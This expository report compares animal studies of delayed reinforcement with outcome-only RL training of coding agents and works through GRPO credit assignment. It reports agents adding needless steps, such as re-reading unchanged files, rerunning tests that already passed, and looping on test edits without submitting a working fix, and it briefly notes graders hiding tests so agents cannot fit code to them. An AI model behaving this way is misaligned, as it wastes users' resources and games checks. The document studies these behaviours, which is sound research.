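# What behavioral research on delayed reinforcement predicts for AI agents trained only on outcomes

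## How animals and AI agents are trained by reward

In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make an animal do it more or less often. Edward Thorndike began studying this systematically in the 1890s with cats that had to pull a cord or push a pole to get out of a box, and from the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner made it a laboratory science. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, trains programs in much the same way, by scoring what a program does and then adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. AI developers now use it to train language models for long tasks such as repairing software, often with a single score at the end. Animal researchers have decades of data on delayed rewards, including on behavior that such rewards strengthen by accident. How far those findings predict the habits of AI agents is an open question.

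### A rat, a lever and a food pellet

The usual apparatus is a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. A hungry rat exploring the chamber eventually presses the lever, and a food pellet drops into the tray. Over the following sessions the rat presses more and more. The pellet is a *reinforcer*, an event that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. The definition depends only on this effect, so a pellet that doesn't affect how often a well-fed rat presses is not a reinforcer for that rat at that moment. Skinner, who worked mostly with pigeons that pecked a key, reported in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist) that a single delivery of food immediately after a peck is enough to raise the rate of pecking.

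Training takes a few days. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, untrained rats first spent two days learning where the food arrives. They then had two sessions in which every press earned a pellet, each ending after 60 pellets or 45 minutes. After that, a press earned a pellet only occasionally, about every 30 seconds on average. The rule for which presses earn food is called a *schedule of reinforcement*, and each common schedule produces its own pattern of pressing.

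| Schedule | Which press earns food | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every press | Fast pressing until the rat is full |
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth press, say | A pause after eating, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | One press in ten on average, unpredictably | Fast pressing with hardly a pause |
| Fixed interval | The first press after a set time | A pause, then faster pressing as the time approaches |
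| Variable interval | The first press after a time that varies | Steady pressing |

If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the animal gradually stops pressing, which is called *extinction*. Extinction usually takes longer when only some presses had produced food than when every press had, so a behavior can continue for quite a while after it stops being rewarded.

When a pellet drops right after a rat's press, the press and the pellet are related in two ways. The first is *contingency*, which means that the reward depends on the behavior, so food is more likely if the rat presses than if it does not. One simple measure of contingency is the difference between those two probabilities. If food arrives in 40% of the ten-second stretches that contain a press and in 5% of those that do not, the difference is 35 percentage points. If the two figures were equal, the contingency would be zero,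 however often food happened to land just after a press. The second is *contiguity*, which is the closeness in time between the behavior and the reward, whether or not one depends on the other.

Experimenters can remove either contingency or contiguity and keep the other. Delaying the pellet after a press weakens the contiguity but leaves the contingency in place. In the prefrontal cortex study, the delay grew in half-second steps up to 8 seconds, and any press during the wait restarted the clock, so food never came sooner than the full delay after the latest press. Delay makes it harder for the animal to identify which action produced the food. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* uses a set-up in which the rat has two levers, one that delivers a pellet for every press and one that does nothing, and has to tell them apart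 even when the pellet comes late.

When a clock drops food at regular times, whatever the animal is doing, there is no contingency between behavior and food, but each delivery still falls close to some behavior. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* notes from earlier studies that response rates are lower when food comes regardless of behavior than when it depends on a response. Skinner used the word "contingent" loosely. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, he wrote that calling a reinforcer contingent on a response may mean "nothing more than that it follows the response". In what follows, contingency always means that the reinforcer actually depends on the response.

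### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Running it repeatedly produces text, one token at a time. The text it produces depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the *harness* in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks. The model writes a little reasoning and a command. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The harness runs this loop and keeps the records. Each round is called a step, or turn. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their software-repair agent three basic tools, for running shell commands,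 viewing and editing files, and submitting the finished work. An attempt ended when the agent submitted or ran out of time, text or turns, with a limit of 150 turns during training. The full record of an attempt, with every step and token the model produced, is called a *trajectory*.

Trajectories have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers assign credit for success, puts the usual range at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Marathoner* (2026) describes some recent systems running much longer, with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, optimizing code for a graphics chip for more than 20 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working on hard tasks for hours or even days. A *long-horizon agent* is an AI model that takes tens to thousands of steps, with tools,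 to finish one task. Strictly, the horizon is the number of steps the task requires.

### The training loop

Training consists of many attempts at many tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) had a set of 1,700 programming tasks. In each round they drew 16 and let the model attempt each one eight times. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes. After each attempt, a *grader*, the program or model that turns a result into a reward, checked the final state of the files. The agent never saw the tests for the behavior the task asked for, so it could not write code to fit them.

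The training program then subtracts the average score for the task from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. If three of eight attempts pass and score 1 while five fail and score 0, the average is 0.375. In the simplest version of the method, each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure has an advantage of −0.375. The program changes the weights so that the tokens the model wrote become more probable in above-average attempts and less probable in below-average ones. Text returned by the tools is left out of this adjustment. The next round starts from the new weights. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes recent work on software agents as using the same cycle of sampling several attempts, testing the patches and comparing the final rewards.

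Because each attempt at a task is compared with the average of all eight, the model learns nothing from that task in a round where every attempt gets the same score. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with pass-or-fail scoring this happens 43% of the time for a task the model solves once in ten tries, and 66% of the time for one it solves once in twenty.

The simplest methods give every token in an attempt the same share of the credit. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it applied the final reward to all the tokens its model produced, including the summaries the model wrote for its own later use. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that when an attempt reaches the right answer, "every single token gets upweighted", including the tokens in mistaken steps along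 the way.

*Outcome-only training* is reinforcement learning in which the only reward is a score for the final result. Song and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 if the submitted change passed every test and 0 otherwise. Actual training recipes often modify this rule. Song and colleagues later gave half the reward to working solutions from attempts that had run out of budget. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit for each requested check that passed, but no credit if the change broke a working feature. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for certain poor tool calls, so its training was not strictly outcome-only. The pure case is still the right place to begin because it shows the effect of a final score when nothing else corrects it.

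### A bug fix in 60 steps

This report uses one example throughout. A user reports that a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file. A coding agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, and sixty steps later it submits a change to one function. Hidden tests then run, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

To fix the crash, the agent finds the function, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines and confirms that the crash is gone. But some of its 60 steps add nothing. It writes a to-do list at step 3 and writes it out again at step 30. It opens the same settings file at steps 4, 19 and 41, although the contents have not changed and are still in the text in front of it. Near the end, it reruns a test three times after the test has passed, with no edits in between. If the fix would have been exactly the same without the lists, the second and third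 readings and the extra tests, then they are *incidental behavior*, which is behavior that occurs on the way to a reward without helping to produce it.

The example is invented, but its proportions are realistic. Song and colleagues collected trajectories from two existing models to train their own, and most of the solved problems took between 20 and 60 turns. Re-reading is common. *SWE-Trail* (2026) found that models trained on recorded attempts at coding tasks made about 15 or 16 repeated file reads per attempt, out of roughly 75 to 85 actions. That is nearly a fifth of all actions, or 11 to 12 steps out of 60. The count includes repeated reads after an edit, some of which are surely useful, so it is an upper limit on wasted re-reading.

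*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses narrower definitions. It counts how often an agent retrieves code it has already retrieved in full, writes nearly identical scripts, or re-runs identical tests on an unchanged patch. In four combinations of model and harness, agents did at least one of these in 79% to 98% of tasks, with an average of 5 to 15 occurrences per task. These behaviors accounted for about 7% of the cost in the most economical combination and 21% to 23% in the other three.

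*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) defines "redundant verification" as establishing a settled fact again without new evidence. Song and colleagues saw an extreme form of this early in their reinforcement learning. In about a fifth of attempts, the agent repeatedly wrote and altered tests until it hit a limit without submitting anything. About 24% of those unsubmitted attempts already contained a working fix. Cursor penalized poor tool calls because its model would create to-do list items and then leave them unfinished.

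These figures don't show where the habits came from. A model may have picked them up before any reinforcement learning, from human-written text or from another model's recorded attempts. The argument below is about how a final reward affects them afterwards.

### The argument

Put together, the animal research and the training loop suggest a short argument.

1. Reward strengthens what precedes it, whether or not that behavior caused it.
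2. The later the reward comes, the more incidental behavior precedes it.
3. Outcome-only training gives one late reward for a whole trajectory.

*Conclusion:* outcome-only training strengthens incidental behavior, and does so more as tasks lengthen.

The first premise, from Skinner, is that conditioning presumably depends only on the order of response and reinforcer and how close together in time they occur. He supported this with pigeons that were fed at set times regardless of what they did, and that took up odd movements with no effect on the feeding. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes something similar in AI agents. When a model writes a malformed command, the harness may return a hint and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeds, the malformed command is rewarded along with the rest of the attempt, even though the harness corrected the mistake.

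The second premise rests on the fact that animals keep doing things while they wait. According to *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD*, a longer delay makes it more likely that the animal has left the state it was in when it responded, so that the reinforcer strengthens some other state instead. A rat that gets its pellet one second after a press has had little time for anything else, but after 30 seconds it may have groomed, sniffed at a corner and visited the tray. For an AI agent, the natural unit of delay is the step. If a coding agent makes its decisive edit at step 20 and is rewarded when it submits, submitting at step 22 leaves one step between the edit and the reward, while submitting at step 60 leaves 39.

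The third premise is about a training method. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for coding agents, which receive a verifiable reward only after a long and expensive series of tool calls. In the research they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

If the argument is right, training the bug-fixing agent with only the final test result as reward should make it re-read unchanged files, rewrite its lists and repeat passed tests more often. Researchers could test this by counting these actions before training, training the agent on thousands of bugs, and then counting again on bugs it has never seen. The increase should be larger for an agent whose training tasks took 600 steps than for one whose tasks took 60.

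## What a delay before reward does to learning

The argument's second premise is that the later a reward arrives, the more incidental behavior precedes it. In animal research, a *delay of reinforcement* is the time between a response and the reward it earns. Longer delays usually make animals learn more slowly and respond less. Animals can still learn with delays of half a minute, but while learning they sometimes put a lot of effort into behavior that earns nothing.

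### Kinds of delay

Suppose a lever press earns a food pellet that drops 10 seconds later. The delay is *signaled* if a light or tone comes on after the press and lasts until the pellet drops, and *unsignaled* if nothing changes. Animals generally respond more when there is a signal, because a signal that regularly comes before food starts to act as a reward itself. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the delay itself therefore leave the signal out.

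The effect of a delay also depends on what happens if the rat presses again during the wait. With a *non-resetting* delay, extra presses don't change when the pellet arrives. A rat that presses again nine seconds into a ten-second delay gets its pellet one second after that press, so the delay it experiences can be much shorter than the one the experimenter set. With a *resetting* delay, as in the prefrontal cortex study, each extra press restarts the delay, which rewards the rat for staying off the lever.

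Changing the procedure can reverse the effect of a longer delay. *A Comparison of Three Procedures for the Establishment of a Novel Response* (Wilkenfield, 1991) compared resetting delays, non-resetting delays and "stacked" delays, in which every press earned its own pellet after the delay. The delays were 4, 8 or 16 seconds, plus a 32-second resetting delay for one more group. All the groups of rats that could earn food learned to press. They reached a steady rate sooner with shorter delays under the resetting and stacked procedures, but sooner with longer delays under the non-resetting procedure.

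Very short delays can even make an animal respond faster. Arbuckle and Lattal (1988), in *Changes in Functional Response Units with Briefly Delayed Reinforcement*, found that pigeons pecked in quick bursts more often when food came half a second after the peck that earned it than when it came immediately. This is probably because half a second leaves time for another peck, so food follows a rapid pair of pecks and the bird repeats the pair, although one peck would have been enough.

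### The delay gradient

The *delay gradient* is the curve showing how a reward's effect on a behavior falls as the time between them grows. One common form is an exponential:

influence = c·e^(−λt) + b

Here t is the time from the response to the reward, c is the extra effect of an immediate reward, and λ is the rate at which this extra effect fades. The curve flattens out at the constant b, which is how often the animal would repeat the response even with a very long delay.

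Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, fitted this formula to data from 16 thirsty rats in a chamber with 20 holes in one wall. A nose poke into one target hole produced a drop of water on a fixed-interval schedule. Pokes into the other 19 produced nothing, or only a brief light or tone. Half the rats came from a strain with high blood pressure used as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and half from the related strain that usually serves as its control. For each poke, the researchers recorded how long it came before the next drop of water and whether the rat poked the same hole again at any time in the following interval. "Influence" is the probability that it did.

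The control strain's values, averaged over individual rats, were c = 0.528, λ = 0.95 per second and b = 0.119. For a poke one second before the water, the formula gives 0.528 × e^(−0.95) + 0.119, or about 0.32. The hypertensive strain had nearly the same c and b, but its λ was 3.89 per second.

| Time from poke to water | Chance of repeating, control strain | Chance of repeating, hypertensive strain |
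|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 1 second | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2 seconds | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 seconds | 0.13 | 0.11 |

By this fit, the extra effect halves about every 0.7 seconds in the control strain and every 0.2 seconds in the other. These figures are uncertain, because when Johansen and colleagues pooled the data from all the rats in each strain, they got halving times of 1.8 and 1.1 seconds. The high rate of repetition close to the water is also partly due to rats returning to the target hole, which they poked far more than any other and which was always the last one poked before water. Leaving out target pokes made the gradients flatter, so closeness to the reward seems to have mattered less for useless pokes than the table suggests.

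Researchers who study choices between rewards mostly use a hyperbola instead:

value = A/(1 + kD)

In the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), V is the reward's present value, A is its size, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose a rat can have one pellet now or four pellets in 20 seconds, and k is 0.2 per second. The single pellet is worth 1 and the four pellets are worth 4/(1 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.8, so the rat takes the single pellet. If both options are delayed by another 10 seconds, the single pellet is worth 0.33 and the four pellets are worth 0.57, so the rat prefers the four. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because every extra second cuts both values by the same proportion.

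The exponential above describes the effect of a reward on a past response, while the hyperbola describes the attraction of a future reward, so one can't simply replace the other. But the two curves differ greatly at long delays. With λ = 0.95, a reward that comes 30 seconds late has less than a trillionth of the extra effect it would have had if it had come immediately. With k = 0.95, the hyperbola still leaves a reward 30 seconds away with about 3% of the attraction of an immediate one. If credit fades exponentially at anything like the rate in these rats, learning across half a minute ought to be impossible.

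### Removing the confounds

In experiments on delayed reward, the animal often already knows the response because the experimenter first trained it with immediate reward. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, found that rats that had learned to press a lever for immediate reward kept pressing when the researchers introduced a 20-second delay. Rats that had the delay from the start pressed little throughout. A test of whether animals can *learn* with delayed reward therefore needs animals that have not been trained in the response.

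Unintended signals are harder to remove. Williams (1996), in *Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum*, reviews early experiments in which the delays were supposedly unsignaled, but some brief change followed the response and predicted food. Even the click of an ordinary lever can be such a signal. Critchfield and Lattal removed the click in 1993 by having rats break a beam of light near the back wall. The rats learned to do this for delayed food without any sound marking a success, but they learned faster with a tone.

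Delay also tends to make rewards rarer, since each one takes longer to arrive, and animals respond less for rarer rewards. Escobar and Bruner (2007), in *Response induction during the acquisition and maintenance of lever pressing*, controlled for this by shortening the average wait before a press could earn food as they lengthened the delay between that press and the food. The two always added up to 32 seconds, so with an 8-second delay, a press could earn food after 24 seconds on average.

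This works only if the rat presses promptly. *Adquisición e inducción de palanqueo en ratas bajo reforzamiento demorado* (Escobar Hernández, 2001), a thesis with the same design, reports how often the rats actually obtained food. Rats with no delay earned close to two pellets a minute. At a 16-second delay, at least two of the three rats earned only about one every two minutes. Some of the fall in pressing at long delays may therefore come from scarcer food, even though the programmed rate was constant.

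A recent experiment has a better control. Khaydarov and Lattal (2026), in *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement*, trained four pairs of pigeons to peck within half a second of each other for food. On one day, the delay before the food grew by 0.1 or 0.25 seconds with every reward. On the next day, the same pair could earn immediate food at the intervals recorded the day before. The pigeons generally coordinated less when food was delayed. Because the timing of rewards was matched, delay must explain most of this difference. The behavior is unusual and the sample is small, but the effect is in the same direction as in single animals.

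### Learning across half a minute

Animals still learn when these confounds are removed. In the best-known experiments, which Williams describes in detail, Lattal and Gleeson (1990) taught rats and pigeons only to eat from the food tray, then gave them a lever or key that produced food after an unsignaled delay of 5 to 30 seconds. The experimenters did not shape the response by rewarding approximations to it. With a resetting delay, each new response restarted the wait, so food never came soon after a response. The animals still began to respond, and their response rates rose over the early sessions. Later experiments found the same in fish.

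Lattal and Gleeson gave several reasons to doubt that food simply made hungry animals more active, so that they hit the lever more. Animals that got food at the same rate regardless of what they did failed to keep responding, and animals that got no food hardly responded at all. Rats still learned when the lever was further from the tray, where food-driven activity should be less likely to hit it. The first response also came minutes to hours after the last free food, which is late for a burst of excitement. But Williams points out that with only one lever in the chamber, food-driven presses look the same as learned ones. A second lever that does nothing would help tell them apart, because food-driven presses should fall on both levers equally.

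*Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* used two levers, a working one that delivered food after 0, 10 or 20 seconds and an idle one that did nothing. In healthy rats, longer delays slowed learning and lowered their final rate of pressing. Every group still pressed the working lever more than the idle one. Pressing on the idle lever rose slightly with delay, but only the 10-second group differed clearly from the group that received food immediately.

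The experiment also included rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a region deep in the front of the brain. These rats pressed more than healthy rats when food came immediately, but less when it came 10 or 20 seconds later. Learning from delayed reward seems to need some mechanism that learning from immediate reward doesn't.

### Levers that do nothing

Rats sometimes press an idle lever at least as much as the one that produces food. The clearest case is in a 1992 article by Wilkenfield, Nickel, Blakely and Poling, who used the three delay procedures in a chamber with one lever of each kind and gave each rat a single eight-hour session. According to Williams, rats with resetting delays often pressed the idle lever as much as the working one, or more.

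Escobar Hernández worked out from the published data how pressing on each lever changed with delay. With a resetting delay, pressing the working lever again postponed the food, but pressing the idle lever didn't. As this delay grew, the rats pressed the working lever less. They pressed the idle lever more at 8 seconds than at 4, and more again at 16, but at 32 seconds they pressed it about as often as at 8. The idle lever overtook the working one only with resetting delays. With non-resetting and stacked delays it always got fewer presses, so a long delay alone is not enough to make a useless response more frequent than a useful one.

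Sutphin, Byrne and Poling confirmed the pattern in 1998 with resetting delays of up to 64 seconds. The longer the delay, the more the rats pressed the idle lever. In another condition, each press on the second lever canceled the next pellet, and presses on it stayed near zero at every delay. Rats evidently can learn to leave a lever alone, even when rewards come very late, if pressing it loses them food. This doesn't settle why they press an idle lever, because canceling the pellet both penalizes the press and prevents food from arriving just after it.

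Escobar and Bruner gave rats a row of seven identical levers, of which only the middle one worked. They tested seven groups of three rats, with non-resetting delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. With delays of 0 or 2 seconds, the rats came to concentrate on the working lever. With 16 or 32 seconds, their presses spread across the whole row.

The wider spread of presses at longer delays would support the argument about AI agents if it arose because rats pressed the useless levers more, but it can also arise because they pressed the working lever less. The thesis by Escobar Hernández, which reports on each rat separately, points mostly to the second explanation. At a delay of one second, two of the three rats pressed a neighboring lever about as often as the working one. At 32 seconds, all three rats hardly pressed the useless levers, apart from a slight increase in one rat toward the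 end. Delay raised the *share* of presses that were useless, largely by reducing presses on the working lever. Each group had only three rats, with large differences among them, so finer comparisons between delays aren't very reliable.

Up to delays of about 8 seconds, rats generally pressed useless levers near the working one more than those further away. This is *response induction*, in which strengthening one response also strengthens others that resemble it. Skinner had found it in the 1930s when he required rats to press with a certain force for food. The rats also made presses that were too weak or too strong, and presses closer to the required force were more common. Similarly, the rats in Johansen and colleagues' experiment poked the hole directly below the target more than any other useless hole. Induction can strengthen a useless response that never comes before a reward, as long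 as it resembles a rewarded one.

### Why delay weakens behavior

Psychologists disagree about what a delay does. The oldest explanation is that it breaks contiguity, the closeness in time between response and reward. A reward strengthens whatever the animal has just done, and the trace of a response made 20 seconds earlier has faded. The gradient fits this explanation, and so does the tendency of pigeons to repeat rapid pairs of pecks when food arrives half a second late.

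Learning with a 30-second resetting delay is hard to explain this way, at least if the gradient is a steep exponential. The explanation could still hold if the gradient is shallower when the animal has less to do. Johansen and colleagues call their gradients short, given what rats can learn in other experiments, and suggest that the many competing holes were part of the reason. That is plausible, but it would mean that no fixed number of seconds describes how far back in time a reward can reinforce behavior.

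On another view, animals respond to the correlation between behavior and reward over a longer stretch of time, and delay makes this correlation harder to detect. The failure of free food to keep animals responding fits this view. So does a further result from Khaydarov and Lattal, whose pigeons kept coordinating up to longer delays when food depended on coordination than when each bird earned food separately. (They did not match the rate of food in that comparison.)

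With stacked delays, every press earns a pellet, so the correlation between presses and pellets is as high as possible. With non-resetting delays, presses during the wait earn nothing. If this correlation were the main influence on learning, stacked delays should produce clearly better learning. In the 1992 experiment, the two procedures produced similar rates of pressing and speeds of learning.

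The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because a correlation depends on the length of the period used to measure it. If every press produces food exactly 20 seconds later, the food always falls outside the ten-second stretch that contains its press. The earlier measure, which compares ten-second stretches with and without a press, therefore makes the contingency look weak or absent, although it would look strong in one-minute stretches. An animal that detects correlations only over short periods will behave much like one that is sensitive to contiguity.

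Delay may also matter because of what the animal does in the gap. Other behavior may get credit for the reward or crowd out the response that works, but it can also help the animal wait. In a 1971 experiment that Williams recounts, Schwartz and Williams rewarded pigeons for a peck only if they had first held off for 6 seconds. The birds earned 4% of the available food. After the researchers added a second key that did nothing, the birds pecked it during the wait, which kept them from pecking the working key too soon, and they eventually earned 70%. Wilkenfield and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their rats, since a rat pressing the idle lever isn't restarting the delay by pressing the working one.

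If behavior that looks useless keeps the animal from spoiling its own reward, it helps to produce that reward and so isn't incidental, even though no pellet depends on it directly. An experimenter can't detect this just by counting presses on an idle lever, but has to remove the lever and see whether the animal then earns less.

Escobar and Bruner provide some evidence against the simplest account of accidental credit, in which rats press a useless lever because they happened to press it just before the food dropped. The delays were non-resetting, so the rats could press during the wait without restarting it, but they pressed all seven levers infrequently during that time. Most useless presses must therefore have come before the press that set up the food. Each rat also mixed useful and useless presses in its own repeating pattern. We would expect these individual patterns if each rat kept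 repeating whatever sequence it had first stumbled on, including the useless presses, because the sequence ended with the useful press. The preference for levers near the working one looks more like induction.

Escobar Hernández proposed superstitious conditioning in the thesis, while the later article describes a response-induction gradient. Both processes may well have occurred. Contiguity explains much of why responding weakens with delay, but making food actually depend on behavior keeps animals responding where contiguity alone should have failed. The available alternatives also affect which useless behavior appears.

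### More useless behavior, or just a larger share?

Premise 2 is surely right about the opportunity for incidental behavior. But the conclusion about AI agents also requires that the late reward strengthen more of this behavior, and the animal evidence for that is mixed. In the two experiments with resetting delays, idle-lever pressing increased as the delay grew, up to 16 seconds in one and beyond that in the other. In the seven-lever experiment, long delays mainly made useful behavior rarer, so useless behavior made up a larger share of the remaining behavior.

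A fading gradient also limits how much incidental behavior a longer task can add. If the bug-fixing agent learned like a rat, with steps in place of seconds and the reward arriving after step 60, the repeated tests near the end would be reinforced most. Re-reading the settings file at step 19 would be reinforced much less, and writing the to-do list at step 3 hardly at all. If the same task took 600 steps, hundreds of additional early steps would be too far from the reward to be reinforced, and the decisive edit might be among them. The agent would learn the task poorly, and most of its habits would come from the last stretch. Incidental behavior would keep accumulating as tasks lengthen only if the reward still strongly reinforced the early steps.

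## How outcome-only training divides credit across a long task

The usual way of training language-model agents applies the final reward at full strength even to the first step, however long the task is. This removes the limit that incidental behavior early in the task would face if reinforcement faded with delay. But under the same mathematics, a step that makes no difference to the result gets no reinforcement on average, which weakens the case for expecting agents to learn incidental behavior.

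### From average reward to a weight update

Training tries to raise the model's average reward. Let P(τ) be the probability that the model produces a trajectory τ, and R(τ) the reward for it. The average reward is then

J = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory. To raise J, the training program needs its *gradient*, written ∇J, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which J rises fastest. Changing the weights changes how likely each trajectory is, but not the reward it earns, so

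∇J = Σ ∇P(τ)·R(τ)

Nobody can add up every possible trajectory. But calculus gives ∇P = P·∇log P, and therefore

∇J = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)·∇log P(τ) = average of R(τ)·∇log P(τ)

This is an average over the model's own trajectories, so the program can estimate it by having the model attempt the task a few times.

The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each token the model wrote and one for each response from the tools. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The tools' responses then drop out, because the model's weights don't affect how a tool responds to a given command. If a_t is the token at position t, s_t is everything that came before it (its *context*), and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave that token, then

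∇J = average of R·Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

Each ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the weights that makes token a_t more probable in context s_t. The program adds these changes over the whole attempt and multiplies the total by the reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE.

### Group-relative credit

REINFORCE gives noisy estimates, and subtracting a typical reward from R makes them less noisy without changing their average. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is the full form of the group comparison described earlier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with this formula:

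advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. In the earlier example of three passes in eight attempts, it is 0.48, so each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has an advantage of −0.77. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and leave the division out.

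Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, with or without the division. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for training with a single reward at the end and no discounting. The reward still to come is the same at every position, and the method subtracts the same group mean from it, so the difference is the same for every token.

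### No delay gradient

Suppose the bug-fixing agent passes in an attempt with an advantage of 1.29. The program multiplies the update by 1.29 for step 1, the decisive edit, the third reading of the settings file at step 41, and the submission at step 60.

The table compares this with three ways credit could fade. The exponential column uses the rate fitted to the control rats, 0.95 per second, with steps in place of seconds. The hyperbolic column uses k = 0.95. The discounting column multiplies the reward by 0.99 for every step between the action and the end. All weights are relative to the last step.

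| Step | Steps before the end | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Discounting at 0.99 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 59 of 60 | 1 | 39% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| 50 of 60 | 10 | 0.007% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 19 of 60 | 41 | practically 0 | 2.5% | 66% | 100% |
| 1 of 60 | 59 | practically 0 | 1.8% | 55% | 100% |
| 1 of 600 | 599 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |

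Treating one second as one step is arbitrary, but a slower exponential decay gives a similar result. At the slower rate from the pooled data, where the effect halves every 1.8 seconds, step 19 would have only about one seven-millionth of the weight of step 60.

Discounting is standard in other branches of reinforcement learning, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in their survey of training methods, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that nearly all frameworks for language models set the discount factor to 1, which means no discounting. A factor just below 1 would shrink the reward much faster if it applied to each token rather than each step. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, a factor of 0.99 per token leaves less than 1% of the reward after one step.

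Discounting would also penalize wasted steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, reading the settings file once unnecessarily shrinks the reward for that choice by 1%, because success comes a step later. Yang and colleagues point out that discounting favors shorter outputs for this reason, and that hardly anyone has tried it on language models. Without discounting, re-reading the file doesn't reduce the reward, as long as the agent still finishes within its limits.

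Agents can learn when early steps get as much credit as late ones. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. The model succeeded in 86% of tasks when all steps shared the same credit from the final outcome, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. It succeeded in 85% when credit came only from comparing steps taken after the same observation, and in 93% with an equal mixture of the two. Under the rats' gradient, steps more than ten before the end would have received almost no credit.

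### A step that changes nothing

Outcome-only training gives an early useless step as much weight as a late useful one. But it doesn't strengthen the useless step on average, because the updates to that step point in different directions and cancel out.

Take one context, say the moment before step 19, and suppose that the agent's next action has no effect on whether the attempt passes, given everything that has happened so far. A, the advantage, then has the same average, Ā, whichever action the agent takes. The average update from this choice is

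average of A·∇log π(a | s) = Ā·Σ π(a | s)·∇log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all the actions the agent could take. Since π·∇log π is just ∇π, the sum equals ∇Σ π(a | s), the gradient of the total probability of all the actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and so is the average update.

Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives this proof for rewards that arrive before an action, which the action can't affect. The proof requires only that the reward not depend on the action given the past, so it also covers later rewards that the action doesn't affect. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) has a general version for any quantity that a random choice doesn't influence. The result still holds after dividing by the standard deviation, because the advantage depends only on the rewards in the group, and a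 useless action affects none of them.

A small example shows how the cancellation works. Say the agent re-reads the settings file 30% of the time at this point and otherwise carries on, and that 40% of attempts pass either way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a single adjustable number, the log-odds of re-reading, control the choice, and let the advantage be the reward minus 0.4. Out of 100 attempts that reach this point, the average outcome is:

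| What the agent does | Result | Attempts | Push toward re-reading, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reads | Pass | 12 | +0.42 | +5.04 |
| Re-reads | Fail | 18 | −0.28 | −5.04 |
| Carries on | Pass | 28 | −0.18 | −5.04 |
| Carries on | Fail | 42 | +0.12 | +5.04 |

The 12 lucky successes raise the probability of re-reading, and the 18 failures lower it by the same amount. The attempts without re-reading also cancel each other. The effects would cancel even without negative advantages. If successes counted 1 and failures 0, the 12 successes with re-reading would contribute 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 and the 28 without it would contribute 28 × (−0.3) = −8.4. The second contribution is negative because probabilities add up to 1, so strengthening one choice always weakens its alternatives.

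The same calculation works for actions that do matter. If the agent takes an action with probability q, and passes with probability p₁ after taking it and p₀ otherwise, then

average push = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

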